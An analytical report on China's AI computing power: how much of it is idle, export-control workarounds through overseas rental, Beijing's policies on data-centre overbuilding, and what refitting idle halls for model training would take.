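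The most striking sign is how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. Until November 2026, they could legally avoid export controls this way, because the chips never entered China and American rules did not cover remote use. Investment in computing centres in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing, according to 虎嗅网. ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews, describes foreign rental as a crucial workaround for developers who want to train the most advanced models.

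The US government then moved to close the gap. A new rule requires suppliers to get a licence for any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s, far too few for frontier training. Centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

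The rule soon led banks to delay or reconsider four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centres, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, although the delay appeared within days of the rule and so probably has earlier causes too.

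### Why companies don't use the idle chips

Foreign rental, like smuggling, suggests that the idle chips in China are poor substitutes for Nvidia's. They probably are, but companies could have other reasons for renting abroad.

Price is one possible explanation, although chip rents in China were low in 2024, when the glut was most obvious. A low hourly rent can also still mean a higher total cost. If a chip rents for half as much per hour but takes three times as long, the same job costs 50% more.

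Software is a better explanation. A company may prefer to pay for Nvidia chips abroad while it can, rather than adapt its programs to Huawei's chips. Its choice would then show that the idle chips are inconvenient, but not that they can't do the work.

Some overseas computing is also unrelated to a shortage at home. Alibaba and ByteDance have customers outside China, and it makes sense to serve them from nearby. The American rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which suggests that its drafters knew this. Companies may also have signed long leases that they must pay for even if cheaper chips become available in China.

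Some of the chips may be idle because potential buyers don't know about them, rather than because buyers have rejected them. When local governments began asking cloud companies to rent their spare capacity, one industry insider told TMTPost, "We didn't even know there were so many GPUs in the country."

The November rule is a better test because it could remove the foreign option. If idle chips were good substitutes, Chinese companies should now be turning to them. But ChinaTechNews describes a rush towards new chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Chinese factories can't keep up with the demand, and ChinaTechNews expects total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. These companies would apparently rather wait for new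 chips than use idle ones.

Only a few weeks have passed, and the companies may still turn to the idle centres. But their plans suggest that the problem isn't simply that the idle chips are Chinese. Alibaba is already using chips it designed to train its next Qwen model, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. The idle chips may be too old, too scattered or too poorly managed to be worth using, which would fit the mismatch view better than Huang's or Patel's.

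### What the government has tried

Beijing first tried to slow construction. According to TMTPost, the NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those that use Huawei chips in one of the eight hubs. It also banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones run at below 50%. Developers scrapped more than 100 projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware.

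Construction has continued despite the limits. Science and Technology Daily counted nearly 150 intelligent-computing projects in operation in late 2024, and the official count had passed 500 by June 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, but the growth is too large for that to explain all of it. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, reports that the coastal town of Shatian announced a 100-billion-yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island in July 2026. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had just opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre, and Qingyang began work the same month on one designed for 100,000 cards. All three places are in or near the hub regions, so the limits may have moved construction more than they reduced it.

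The government also requires data centres to use at least 60% of their capacity. Some in western China use 20% to 30%, according to ASPI Strategist. The requirement may achieve little even where centres meet it. If inspectors measure utilisation by racks in use, as the Beijing city government does, a centre could comply by filling its racks with idle chips.

Other measures are meant to bring customers to the idle chips. The industry ministry has been planning a national cloud platform with the three state telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. It would collect unused computing power from across the country and sell it through one network. Many western centres exceed the target delay of 20 milliseconds. Because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software, Tom's Hardware suggests that the platform may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would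 fill the Nvidia centres and do less for Huawei's. The platform has not yet solved the problem. Zheng was still describing the same mismatches in November 2026, more than a year after Reuters reported the plan.

Some local governments have tried smaller fixes. When Dezhou, a city in Shandong, sought bids for a centre worth about 200 million yuan, it asked bidders to run the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue. Unlike a contract for construction alone, these terms give the builder a reason to care about customers.

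Since 2023 local governments have also issued computing vouchers, which pay part of a customer's bill. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous vouchers than poorer places such as Kunming, according to ASPI Strategist, so the vouchers make the richer cities even more attractive and do little for remote centres.

In November 2025 China introduced discounts of up to 50% on electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. ASPI Strategist takes the discounts as a sign of weak demand, but they may only make up for the chips' inefficiency. Ascend 910Cs use about twice the electricity of Nvidia's B200s for the same rated speed, so halving the price of electricity would make the power bills about equal.

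### The case for building early

Some analysts see a deliberate strategy in the building boom. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie China, Ma (2026) points to the national energy plan of June 2026. The plan treats computing power as a source of electricity demand and calls for connecting it directly to clean energy, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure. Western China produces more wind and solar power than it can use, and China's growing exports of clean-energy equipment have annoyed other countries. Data centres could use the surplus at home. Ma also thinks China has invested too little in them, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones by about eight to one.

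Using data centres to absorb surplus electricity works only if the centres have work to do. An empty hall uses almost no power, and idle chips use much less than busy ones. If Beijing wants to pursue this strategy, it has another reason to find customers for the data centres it already has.

Another defence is that China has to practise with its own chips. Some of TMTPost's sources expected foreign restrictions to tighten and thought some waste was acceptable if it helped Huawei's software mature quickly. The November 2026 rule bears out their prediction about restrictions. Other sources expected the transition to take three to five years and thought that building quickly in the meantime would waste a great deal. Engineers find and fix software problems by running real jobs, so idle chips give them little practice.

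Building early makes more sense for data halls than for chips. A building and its grid connection take years to complete and stay useful for decades, so it can be sensible to finish them before customers arrive. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so a chip bought in 2023 and left idle has already lost much of its useful life.

Xi Jinping doesn't seem to think all of the boom was intended either. At a Communist Party meeting he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and warned officials against investing recklessly and leaving others with the debts. Local-government investment companies often pay for the centres, according to 虎嗅网, and many were deeply in debt before they started. Guizhou, long the showcase of Eastern Data, Western Compute, has yet to make a profit on its data centres.

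## How much capacity China has and how much is idle

The Chinese government publishes totals of China's AI computing power but no list of the chips behind them. Analysts abroad have tried to count the chips, and one research firm has mapped the buildings that house them. This work gives a fair idea of how much hardware China has. Estimates of how much is idle are less reliable, mostly because they are percentages that rarely come with a clear statement of what was measured.

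### The official totals

Figures for AI computing power come from the industry ministry and the National Data Administration.

| Date | EFLOPS | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 780–788 | Both bodies |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400–2,450 | National Data Administration and a state data institute |

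The 788 EFLOPS figure is from CAICT and is in FP16. The head of the National Data Administration gave 780 in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The December figure, also in FP16, is from the administration's annual report, as summarised by Xinhua. A vice-minister of industry announced the March figure, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). For June 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS to Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, while 虎嗅网 attributes 2,450 to the National Data Administration.

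Neither report of the June 2026 total gives a number format, but Hu's remarks settle it. He described his figure as 50.9% higher than at the end of 2025, and 1,590 plus 50.9% is 2,399. He was evidently continuing the FP16 series. An H100 performs about 990 trillion FP16 operations a second, so the higher June total comes to:

2,450 × 10¹⁸ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 million H100-equivalents

If the total had been in FP8, it would have been worth only about 1.2 million.

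Officials may have changed what they count. CAICT reports that in early 2025 the eight hubs of Eastern Data, Western Compute had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. That was less than a quarter of the national AI total in June 2025. Yet Hu put the hubs' share of the national AI total at nearly 90% in June 2026, or about 2,150 EFLOPS. AI capacity in the hubs can hardly have grown twelvefold in 15 months. Perhaps the earlier figure covered only designated zones within the hubs and the later one whole regions.

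The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur separately estimated China's AI computing power at 725 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, Gu reported. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 53% above that forecast. IDC may have underestimated growth, or the two figures may cover different things.

### Counting the chips

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented. These are its results in millions of H100-equivalents:

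| Where the chips came from | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggling | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. ChinaTalk took these figures, and those for Huawei's chips, from Epoch AI. It converted the chips to H100 equivalents using their 8-bit speeds, whereas the official totals use 16-bit speeds, but this makes little difference. The Ascend 910C, for example, counts as 0.77 of an H100 at 8-bit and 0.76 at 16-bit.

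Smuggling is much harder to estimate. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation to show how much the total could vary. It calculated the total 200,000 times, each time picking a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. The median was 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, to 312,000, after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

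ChinaTalk calls the rental of chips abroad "the mother of all uncertainties". Its estimate starts from known projects, above all a ByteDance cluster in Johor, and adds an allowance for undiscovered clusters. These chips are outside China, so they can't be part of China's idle domestic capacity. Without them, the count is about 1.8 million.

Epoch AI estimates the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 1.8 million in China make up about 9% of it. Huang's remark that the United States has 100 times more computing power than anywhere else is hard to reconcile with these estimates, because 100 times China's capacity would be nine times the world's total.

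Most of China's chips are weak compared with the H100. The legal purchases and Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count total about 4.4 million cards but only 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the average card equals about 0.3 of an H100. A third of the cards are H20s. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 may be better than the H100 at inference because of its fast memory, so this conversion understates its value for that work.

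A companion article, ChinaTalk's *A Demand-Side Analysis*, instead estimates how many chips China's AI services need. It calculates that inference would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. It also estimates that deployed inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference.

For training, the article begins with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises them by half, on the assumption that Chinese laboratories understate their use. It then estimates how many such runs all the country's developers carry out, which gives 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes 128,000 chips. Together with the inference chips, this makes about 558,000. The last step assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment:

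558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The result matches the supply count almost exactly, and ChinaTalk says its two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the 20% utilization rate comes from conversations and the range other commentators use. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. This count is not evidence that 80% of China's chips are idle, because the calculation starts from that assumption.

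The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time. About 271,000 chips would be working at a given moment, with training averaged over the year. Dividing that number by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

The estimate of inference demand is also too uncertain to confirm the estimate of chip supply. Chinese models handled more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to official figures in CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services. To estimate business use, ChinaTalk assumes an H100 processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100s, far more than China has by any of these counts. The comparison isn't exact, because the official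 figure presumably includes the text users send in, which chips process much faster than the text they generate.

### What the agreement is worth

The official total of 2.5 million is hard to compare with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. The official total should cover only facilities in China, while ChinaTalk's includes a million H100-equivalents abroad. The official figure is also for June 2026, several months after ChinaTalk made its count.

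A fairer comparison is between the official total for December 2025, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. Excluding smuggled chips, which their owners may not report, lowers ChinaTalk's figure to about 1.4 million. Either way, the two figures are within about 15% of each other. ChinaTalk's estimate is based mainly on chip sales and the official total presumably on what Chinese data centres report, so their agreement is evidence that the stock was between one and three million at the end of 2025.

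The match between ChinaTalk's count and the official total depends on the date of the comparison, though. Six months earlier, the official figure would have looked far too low. It doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by about 800,000 H100-equivalents. All the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, which Huawei had been making since early 2024, come to only about 700,000. Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 had ended in April. New chips alone therefore probably can't explain the rise. Data centres may have switched on chips bought earlier, or officials may have begun to count centres that they had missed.

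### Buildings and electricity

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures data centres by power. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and finds over 24 gigawatts of capacity. That excludes about 20 gigawatts under way with expected dates and another 30 gigawatts that developers have only announced. Other published estimates differ from one another by a factor of 15, probably largely because they treat such projects differently.

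The official rack count gives a higher figure. Xinhua reported that China had 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts each, that is 34 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis covers about 60 operators and may miss many small sites.

Most of this 24 gigawatts of capacity isn't for AI. 2.5 million H100s would need about 3.2 gigawatts, at 780 chips per megawatt. China's weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, and cooling adds to the total, but even three times as much would be less than 10 gigawatts. The rest serves ordinary computing or is vacant, so the vacancy rate for all data centres is a poor measure of how many AI chips are idle.

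Everlyn and colleagues describe vacancy in China's data centres as high but also find a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute the vacancy to an industry that grew up serving many small customers and built too much for them. They say operators are filling new AI data centres remarkably quickly. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity, or roughly 5 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it.

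Electricity use offers a rough check on how full the buildings are. China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to the Xinzhi Observatory, an average of 19.4 gigawatts. Some of that went to cooling and other overheads. China Securities Journal reported in August 2025 that the average centre drew 1.42 units of electricity for every unit its computers used. The computers therefore drew about 13.7 gigawatts. Racks in use in the middle of that year, 10.85 million of them, had a rated capacity of 27.1 gigawatts:

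13.7 / 27.1 ≈ 51%

About half of the rated power was in use. Idle servers still draw some power, so the share doing useful work was probably lower.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

The best-known estimate, that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, is also the hardest to defend. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a JPMorgan report, repeated the figure from someone else's estimate. In July 2026 the Xinzhi Observatory described how the report's line had spread through China's AI industry.

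The number was at least a year old by then, if it is the same one. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The original claim was therefore about new capacity, much of which would be unused in any country because operators need time to install equipment and find customers. JPMorgan's version covered data centres in general, old and new.

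The Xinzhi Observatory objects that this number combines ordinary hosting centres, cloud centres, supercomputers and AI centres, which have very different rates of use. It still gives the number some weight because it considers it well established that many local AI centres are little used.

The electricity figures count more heavily against JPMorgan's version. Suppose that 80% of rack capacity was switched off in 2025 and the other 20% ran at full power all year. With cooling, the country's data centres would have used:

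27.1 GW × 0.2 × 1.42 × 8,760 hours ≈ 67 billion kilowatt-hours

They actually used two and a half times as much. Idle servers that were left on could explain some of the difference, but most readers wouldn't call a building full of running servers an idle data centre. This check doesn't rule out that 80% of AI chips were idle, because AI chips use too little of the electricity to affect the total much.

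虎嗅网 makes a related mistake. It says more than half of the 500 intelligent-computing centres are vacant, but the national figures it gives are average rates of use. If all 500 ran at 30%, the average would be 30% and none would be vacant.

### Estimates of about 30%

Several other estimates put utilisation at around 30%, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. Reuters's sources said in 2025 that some data centres ran at 20% to 30%, which may well be right for the centres they knew but isn't a national average. Inspur's research institute gives a national average of about 30% for all intelligent-computing centres, but neither 虎嗅网 nor the Xinzhi Observatory explains how the institute calculated it. A formula from Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also gives 30%, but it counts slow-running chips as partly unused.

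CAICT reports that usage differs greatly between centres, and that those led by local governments or state investment companies have the most room to improve. 虎嗅网 describes a computing park in the west that used less than half of its capacity over the year. Its new hall, designed for 100,000 Chinese-made cards, had equipment in less than 20% of its racks. By contrast, CAICT reports that a centre in Ningbo, on the east coast, has run at over 80% since it opened in January 2023, and that a small centre in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, was more than 80% full within three months. CAICT presents these two as successes, so they are hardly typical.

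### The card-hour figures

The most informative estimate is from CAICT, which found, according to 虎嗅网, that China's AI computing supply in 2025 was about 3.8 billion card-hours, of which users took 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Because both amounts are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 39%.

Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, these totals give an average number of cards:

3.8 billion / 8,760 ≈ 434,000 cards available

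1.4 billion / 8,760 ≈ 160,000 cards in use

The remaining 274,000 cards were idle on average. This could mean 274,000 cards did nothing all year, or all 434,000 were idle for about 15 hours a day. A long training run needs cards that are free for months, and the totals don't show how many there are.

The total of 434,000 is surprisingly small, about a tenth of the 4.4 million cards in ChinaTalk's count, even excluding smuggled ones. CAICT's own November 2025 report cites an IDC estimate that buyers in China bought more than 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024. Installation delays can't explain the gap, since most cards sold in 2024 should have been running for much of 2025.

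CAICT probably counted only some of China's chips, most likely those that operators rent to outside customers. Its April 2026 report treats the card-hour as a standard unit for trading computing power. CAICT also runs a national platform that had signed up more than 100 providers by July 2025, according to China Securities Journal, and the survey data could come from that platform. If CAICT counted only rented chips, the survey would exclude those that Alibaba or ByteDance use for their own models.

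An older figure points the same way. TMTPost reported that intelligent-computing centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million, or about 32%, as ChinaTalk recounts. Here are the two periods side by side, converted into average cards:

| | First half of 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards available | 389,000 | 434,000 |
| Cards in use | 128,000 | 160,000 |
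| Cards idle | 261,000 | 274,000 |
| Share in use | about 33% | about 37% |

If both figures belong to the same series, the number of available cards rose by only about 12%, even though China was buying millions of chips. Most of the new chips must have gone to places the series doesn't cover. Use grew by 25%, twice as fast as supply, but the number of cards in use still rose by less than the number available, so more cards were idle.

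These figures therefore can't be scaled up to the whole country. If 63% of all 4.4 million cards were idle, there would be 2.8 million idle cards, ten times as many as the survey found. The big technology companies would have to leave their chips idle as often as the surveyed centres do, which seems unlikely. China Securities Journal reported that Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because for a long time it could not buy enough chips.

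The 274,000 idle cards would equal about 85,000 H100s if they were as powerful as the average card in ChinaTalk's count. They could be weaker, since Caijing found that many of the least-used clusters ran on Chinese chips.

### How much idleness is normal

No cloud company keeps all its chips busy, because it needs spare capacity for peak hours and breakdowns, and because customers come and go. According to ChinaTalk's summary, TMTPost considers 40% to 60% utilisation reasonable for public clouds and 25% to 40% reasonable for government ones. It is therefore normal for a public cloud to have 40% to 60% of its capacity idle.

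By this standard, 36.8% is a little low for a public cloud and normal for a government one. TMTPost published these norms alongside a proposal from Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud that more of the country's computing power should go through cloud services. Both companies would benefit from that, so the norms may be somewhat skewed in their favor. TMTPost also says privately run computing resources generally reach no more than 5%, which can't be true of a busy AI cluster. The University of Chicago's cluster, for example, had jobs assigned to its chips for 73.5% of all hours.

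The norms are still useful for estimating how much of the idle capacity better management could recover. This is how many more of the 434,000 surveyed cards would be working at higher rates of use:

| Utilisation | Extra cards in use | Cards still idle |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the low end for public clouds | 14,000 | 260,000 |
| 60%, the high end | 100,000 | 174,000 |
| 73.5%, as at Chicago | 159,000 | 115,000 |

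Even at the high end of the normal range, nearly two-thirds of the idle cards would stay idle. A government that turned away ordinary customers could free more, but it would then be taking over cards in use as well as idle ones.

### Which estimates to trust

For total computing power, ChinaTalk's supply count deserves the most weight because ChinaTalk lists the components and acknowledges how uncertain they are. The official series is more recent and covers the whole country, but its sudden doubling and the odd figures for the hubs make it less reliable as a measure of growth. ChinaTalk's demand count deserves the least weight. For buildings, SemiAnalysis has the most detailed data.

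The estimates of use are all weaker than these. From most to least trustworthy, they are:

1. **CAICT's 36.8% for 2025.** It compares two stated quantities in a clear unit. Its main weakness is that the public figures don't identify the centres behind them.
2. **TMTPost's 32% for early 2024.** It has the same strengths and the same weakness, but is much older.
3. **Reuters's 20–30%.** It is plausible for some badly used centres, and should not be applied to the rest.
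4. **Inspur's 30%.** It claims to cover every intelligent-computing centre, but comes without a method.
5. **The 80% figure.** It began as an upper limit for new capacity and has since become a claim about all data centres, which the electricity figures contradict.

None of these gives a reliable idle rate for all of China's AI chips, because the best one covers only about a tenth of them. If the other nine-tenths were in use 55% of the time, ChinaTalk's estimate for deployed inference chips, average use across the country would be about 53%. If they were in use only 20% of the time, as ChinaTalk assumes for the whole stock, the average would be about 22%. The large companies complain of shortages, so the higher figure is more likely for their chips, but nobody has published a count of the chips that speculators and smaller firms bought and never used.

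## Whether an idle data centre can be refitted for training

Whether an idle site could train a large model depends on the building, the chips already in it and how the operator has connected them. The national figures do not show whether any particular site could do so.

### What a training cluster needs from a building

Older data centres supply far too little power to each rack for AI training. Racks of 2.5 kilowatts were once standard in China, but racks of 8, 20 or even 50 kilowatts are increasingly common, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. 360 Smart Cloud's *AI Compute Era* gives 4 to 8 kilowatts per rack for most older internet and cloud data centres. Huawei Digital Power's *AIDC Facility Reference Design White Paper* (2025) gives 50 kilowatts for AI racks today and forecasts at least 300 in future.

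An operator can partly work around a low limit on power per rack by spreading the servers out. A server with eight H100s could use the space and power allowance of four old racks. This is harder with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which draws nearly 600 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* A hall with 1,000 standard racks has enough power for four of these systems, or 1,536 chips. Chinese chipmakers are moving further towards large linked systems. 杨 (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that Huawei displayed a system of 1,024 linked Ascend cards at a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, and that almost every other computing company there had a similar product.

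Dense racks also need liquid cooling, which usually means pumping coolant through metal plates on top of the chips. Huawei says liquid now removes about 70% of an AI rack's heat. Most older halls have only air cooling. Range Intelligent Computing Technology (润泽科技), a large Chinese data-centre operator, told investors in April 2025 that most Nvidia H20 servers use air cooling, while Chinese hardware is better suited to liquid. An old hall may therefore be adequate for the Nvidia chips that China can no longer easily buy but poorly suited to the Huawei systems replacing them.

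Liquid-cooled racks are heavy, and their pipes and cables take up a lot of height. A voluntary design standard from the Guangdong Cloud Computing Application Association (广东省云计算应用协会), published in November 2025, sets lower minimums for refitted halls than for new ones:

| | Refitted hall | New AI hall |
|---|---|---|
| Floor strength | About 800 kg per square metre | About 1,200 kg, or 1,600 kg for racks of 40 kW or more |
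| Height under the beams | 3 metres | 4 to 4.8 metres, depending on the cooling |
| Cooling for racks above 40 kW | Air, if liquid is hard to install | Liquid preferred |

A hall that barely meets the refit standard could still be unsuitable for the densest equipment. Huawei says an AI rack weighs about 1,300 kilograms and will weigh more than 2,000 kilograms at 300 kilowatts. It suggests strengthening weak floors or spacing the racks further apart, and recommends a total height of seven metres for new halls.

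Spacing the racks out makes the network harder to build. In an ordinary cloud data centre, thousands of unrelated customers send data at different times, so the traffic evens out. During training, all the chips exchange results at about the same moment. *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* calls this a fundamental difference that makes the network load hard to balance. Huawei says an AI centre needs ten times as many network cables as an ordinary one, and that the chips within one of its large systems must be close together to keep delays short.

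The storage must be fast as well as large. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 14 terabytes, because it includes both the parameters and the training software's working values. Saving it in one minute requires writing more than 230 gigabytes a second.

The operator also needs staff who can deal with constant breakdowns. If each card failed only once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would still lose one every four or five hours:

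5 × 8,760 hours / 10,000 ≈ 4.4 hours

### Fake, pseudo and true clusters

According to ChinaTalk, An Lin of Alibaba Cloud describes three kinds of "10,000-card cluster". In a fake cluster, the cards are scattered over several sites. In a pseudo cluster, all the cards are at one site, but the operator divides them between jobs that train different models. In a true cluster, the network and scheduling software let all 10,000 cards train a single model together.

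Many idle cards are probably in fake clusters or in no cluster at all. Few of the speculators who hoarded cards knew how to connect them. A local-government centre with 1,000 cards would have to be combined with nine others of the same size to form a 10,000-card cluster. Whether such sites could train a model together over long-distance links is a separate question.

Half-empty data centres in western China are often not AI clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, cites a Beijing industry association's finding that operators were using only 34% to 41% of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many western centres mainly stored data. A manager at a data investment company in Zhongwei said the data centre there still mostly rented out racks. The city has since changed its incentives to reward builders only once they have found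 customers and installed the equipment.

Idle cards in pseudo clusters are the best candidates for refitting. A cloud company may have a good network but rent out its cards a few hundred at a time because customers want them in those quantities. It could turn the site into a true cluster by ending those contracts and running one large job. If the network connects only small groups of cards, the company would have to rebuild it.

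State telecoms operators are most likely to own such sites. An expert told TMTPost that these operators had built clusters with tens of thousands of cards before customers were ready to use Chinese chips. 郭 reports low server utilisation at centres with 10,000-card clusters, which also suggests that some large sites have unused cards. Neither source reports how many of these clusters have a network that can support a single job.

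The official count doesn't settle this either. The industry ministry counts 42 clusters of 10,000 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling*, but doesn't say how many are true 10,000-card clusters. The article puts their combined capacity at more than 1,590 EFLOPS, but that was the official total for all of China's AI computing at the end of 2025. If the 42 clusters held all of that capacity, they would average 38,000 H100-equivalents each.

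### Converting a site

A data-centre building with a 20-megawatt supply, the top of the 10 to 20 megawatt range that Huawei says is typical, could power 26 CloudMatrix systems with 9,984 chips. This estimate uses ChinaTalk's method, which sets aside about 10% of the power for cooling and other overheads and 12% for ordinary servers and storage, leaving 15.6 megawatts for the CloudMatrix systems. If the building were only as efficient as the average Chinese data centre, it could run 19 systems, or about 7,300 chips.

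At best, one large building could hold the 10,000-card cluster that CAICT considers necessary for pre-training a large model. A frontier run would need several such buildings close together, or a much larger one.

The operator would first survey the site, checking the grid connection, the floor, the ceiling height and whether the doors and lifts are large enough for the racks. The Guangdong standard also requires structural and earthquake checks before a refit. Many sites would fail at this stage. Range converted only some of its low-power halls. It told investors that competition was fiercest among scattered low-power sites that owners cannot convert. The sites with the most trouble finding customers may therefore be the least suitable for a refit.

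Engineers then work on the power and cooling. If the chilled-water plant is big enough, they can connect the new liquid cooling to it. Otherwise they have to add another source of cooling, and possibly new transformers and backup power. *Risk-Informed Multi-Objective Techno-Economic Assessment*, a 2026 study of air-cooled centres of 1 to 4 megawatts, notes that limited electrical capacity often makes a full replacement impractical. Even a 4-megawatt site could run only five CloudMatrix systems, with 1,920 chips in total.

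Range's 2024 refit gives some idea of the time and cost. Customers began to move servers back into the converted halls towards the end of that year, and by the end of March 2025 Range was billing for more than 90% as much power there as before. The work reduced its 2024 profit by about 300 million yuan ($42 million), because customers stopped paying for the racks they had vacated while depreciation continued. The owner of an idle hall would have no such fees to lose, but would still have to pay for the construction work, which that figure doesn't cover.

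The chips are by far the largest expense. At ChinaTalk's figure of $8 million each, 26 CloudMatrix systems would cost $208 million. About 1,470 servers with eight H200s each would use the same power and cost roughly $660 million, though prices in China vary widely. Either plan depends on whether the operator can get the chips.

An owner with good chips and a poor network could fix the network for a small fraction of what the chips cost. ChinaTalk's estimates for switches and cables come to about $27 million for the H200 servers, or 4% of the hardware bill. The servers may need work too. Range took apart the high-performance servers it bought and fitted them with matching processors, memory, disks and network cards to raise model FLOP utilisation. A site that has accumulated servers from several suppliers would probably need more work.

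Testing begins with single cards and links and moves on to progressively larger jobs. Engineers replace faulty parts, tune the software and practise restarting from a checkpoint. Huawei's construction times exclude this stage because they end when a hall is ready for its servers. Some centres never complete it properly. The Economic Daily gives an example in which staff did not know their chips' software libraries. New management might help such a site more than new equipment. Insiders expected the government to take over failing centres and give them to more capable operators, according to Shilov's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.

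### Building a new centre instead

Huawei advises customers to build new AI centres and to refit old ones only when they can't build. One reason it gives is that AI chips change quickly, so a hall refitted for today's racks may be inadequate for the next generation. Huawei sells cooling and power equipment for both kinds of project, so it has no obvious commercial reason to favour new buildings.

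New construction in China is also fast. Everlyn and colleagues report that developers routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, often using prefabricated modules. Huawei says the traditional approach, in which builders put up the structure first and choose the electrical and cooling equipment only after the customer has chosen its servers, takes 18 to 24 months. It says its own approach takes about 14 months for the structure and main equipment, and three months for the rest once the customer's needs are known. These estimates may have different starting points.

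Range chose to refit in 2024 because AI customers wanted space immediately and its new centres were not ready. Refitting is faster only until those new centres open. Range said it had no plans to refit the converted halls again during the life of their current servers, and expected its next round of conversions in two to three years.

A new centre can also be designed for a particular customer. According to a company filing in China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026), operators who rent out whole data centres usually need one to two years or more to win a customer, partly because the site and design have to match that customer's needs. A local government that built a hall without a customer could not match it to one, and the eventual tenant may want something different.

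### Moving the chips

If a site has good chips but a bad building, its owner could move the chips. Transport is manageable, since an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-card cluster weigh around 160 tonnes. Cards that have never been used would be even easier to move, and Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) reported that many cards bought during the boom were still in their packaging.

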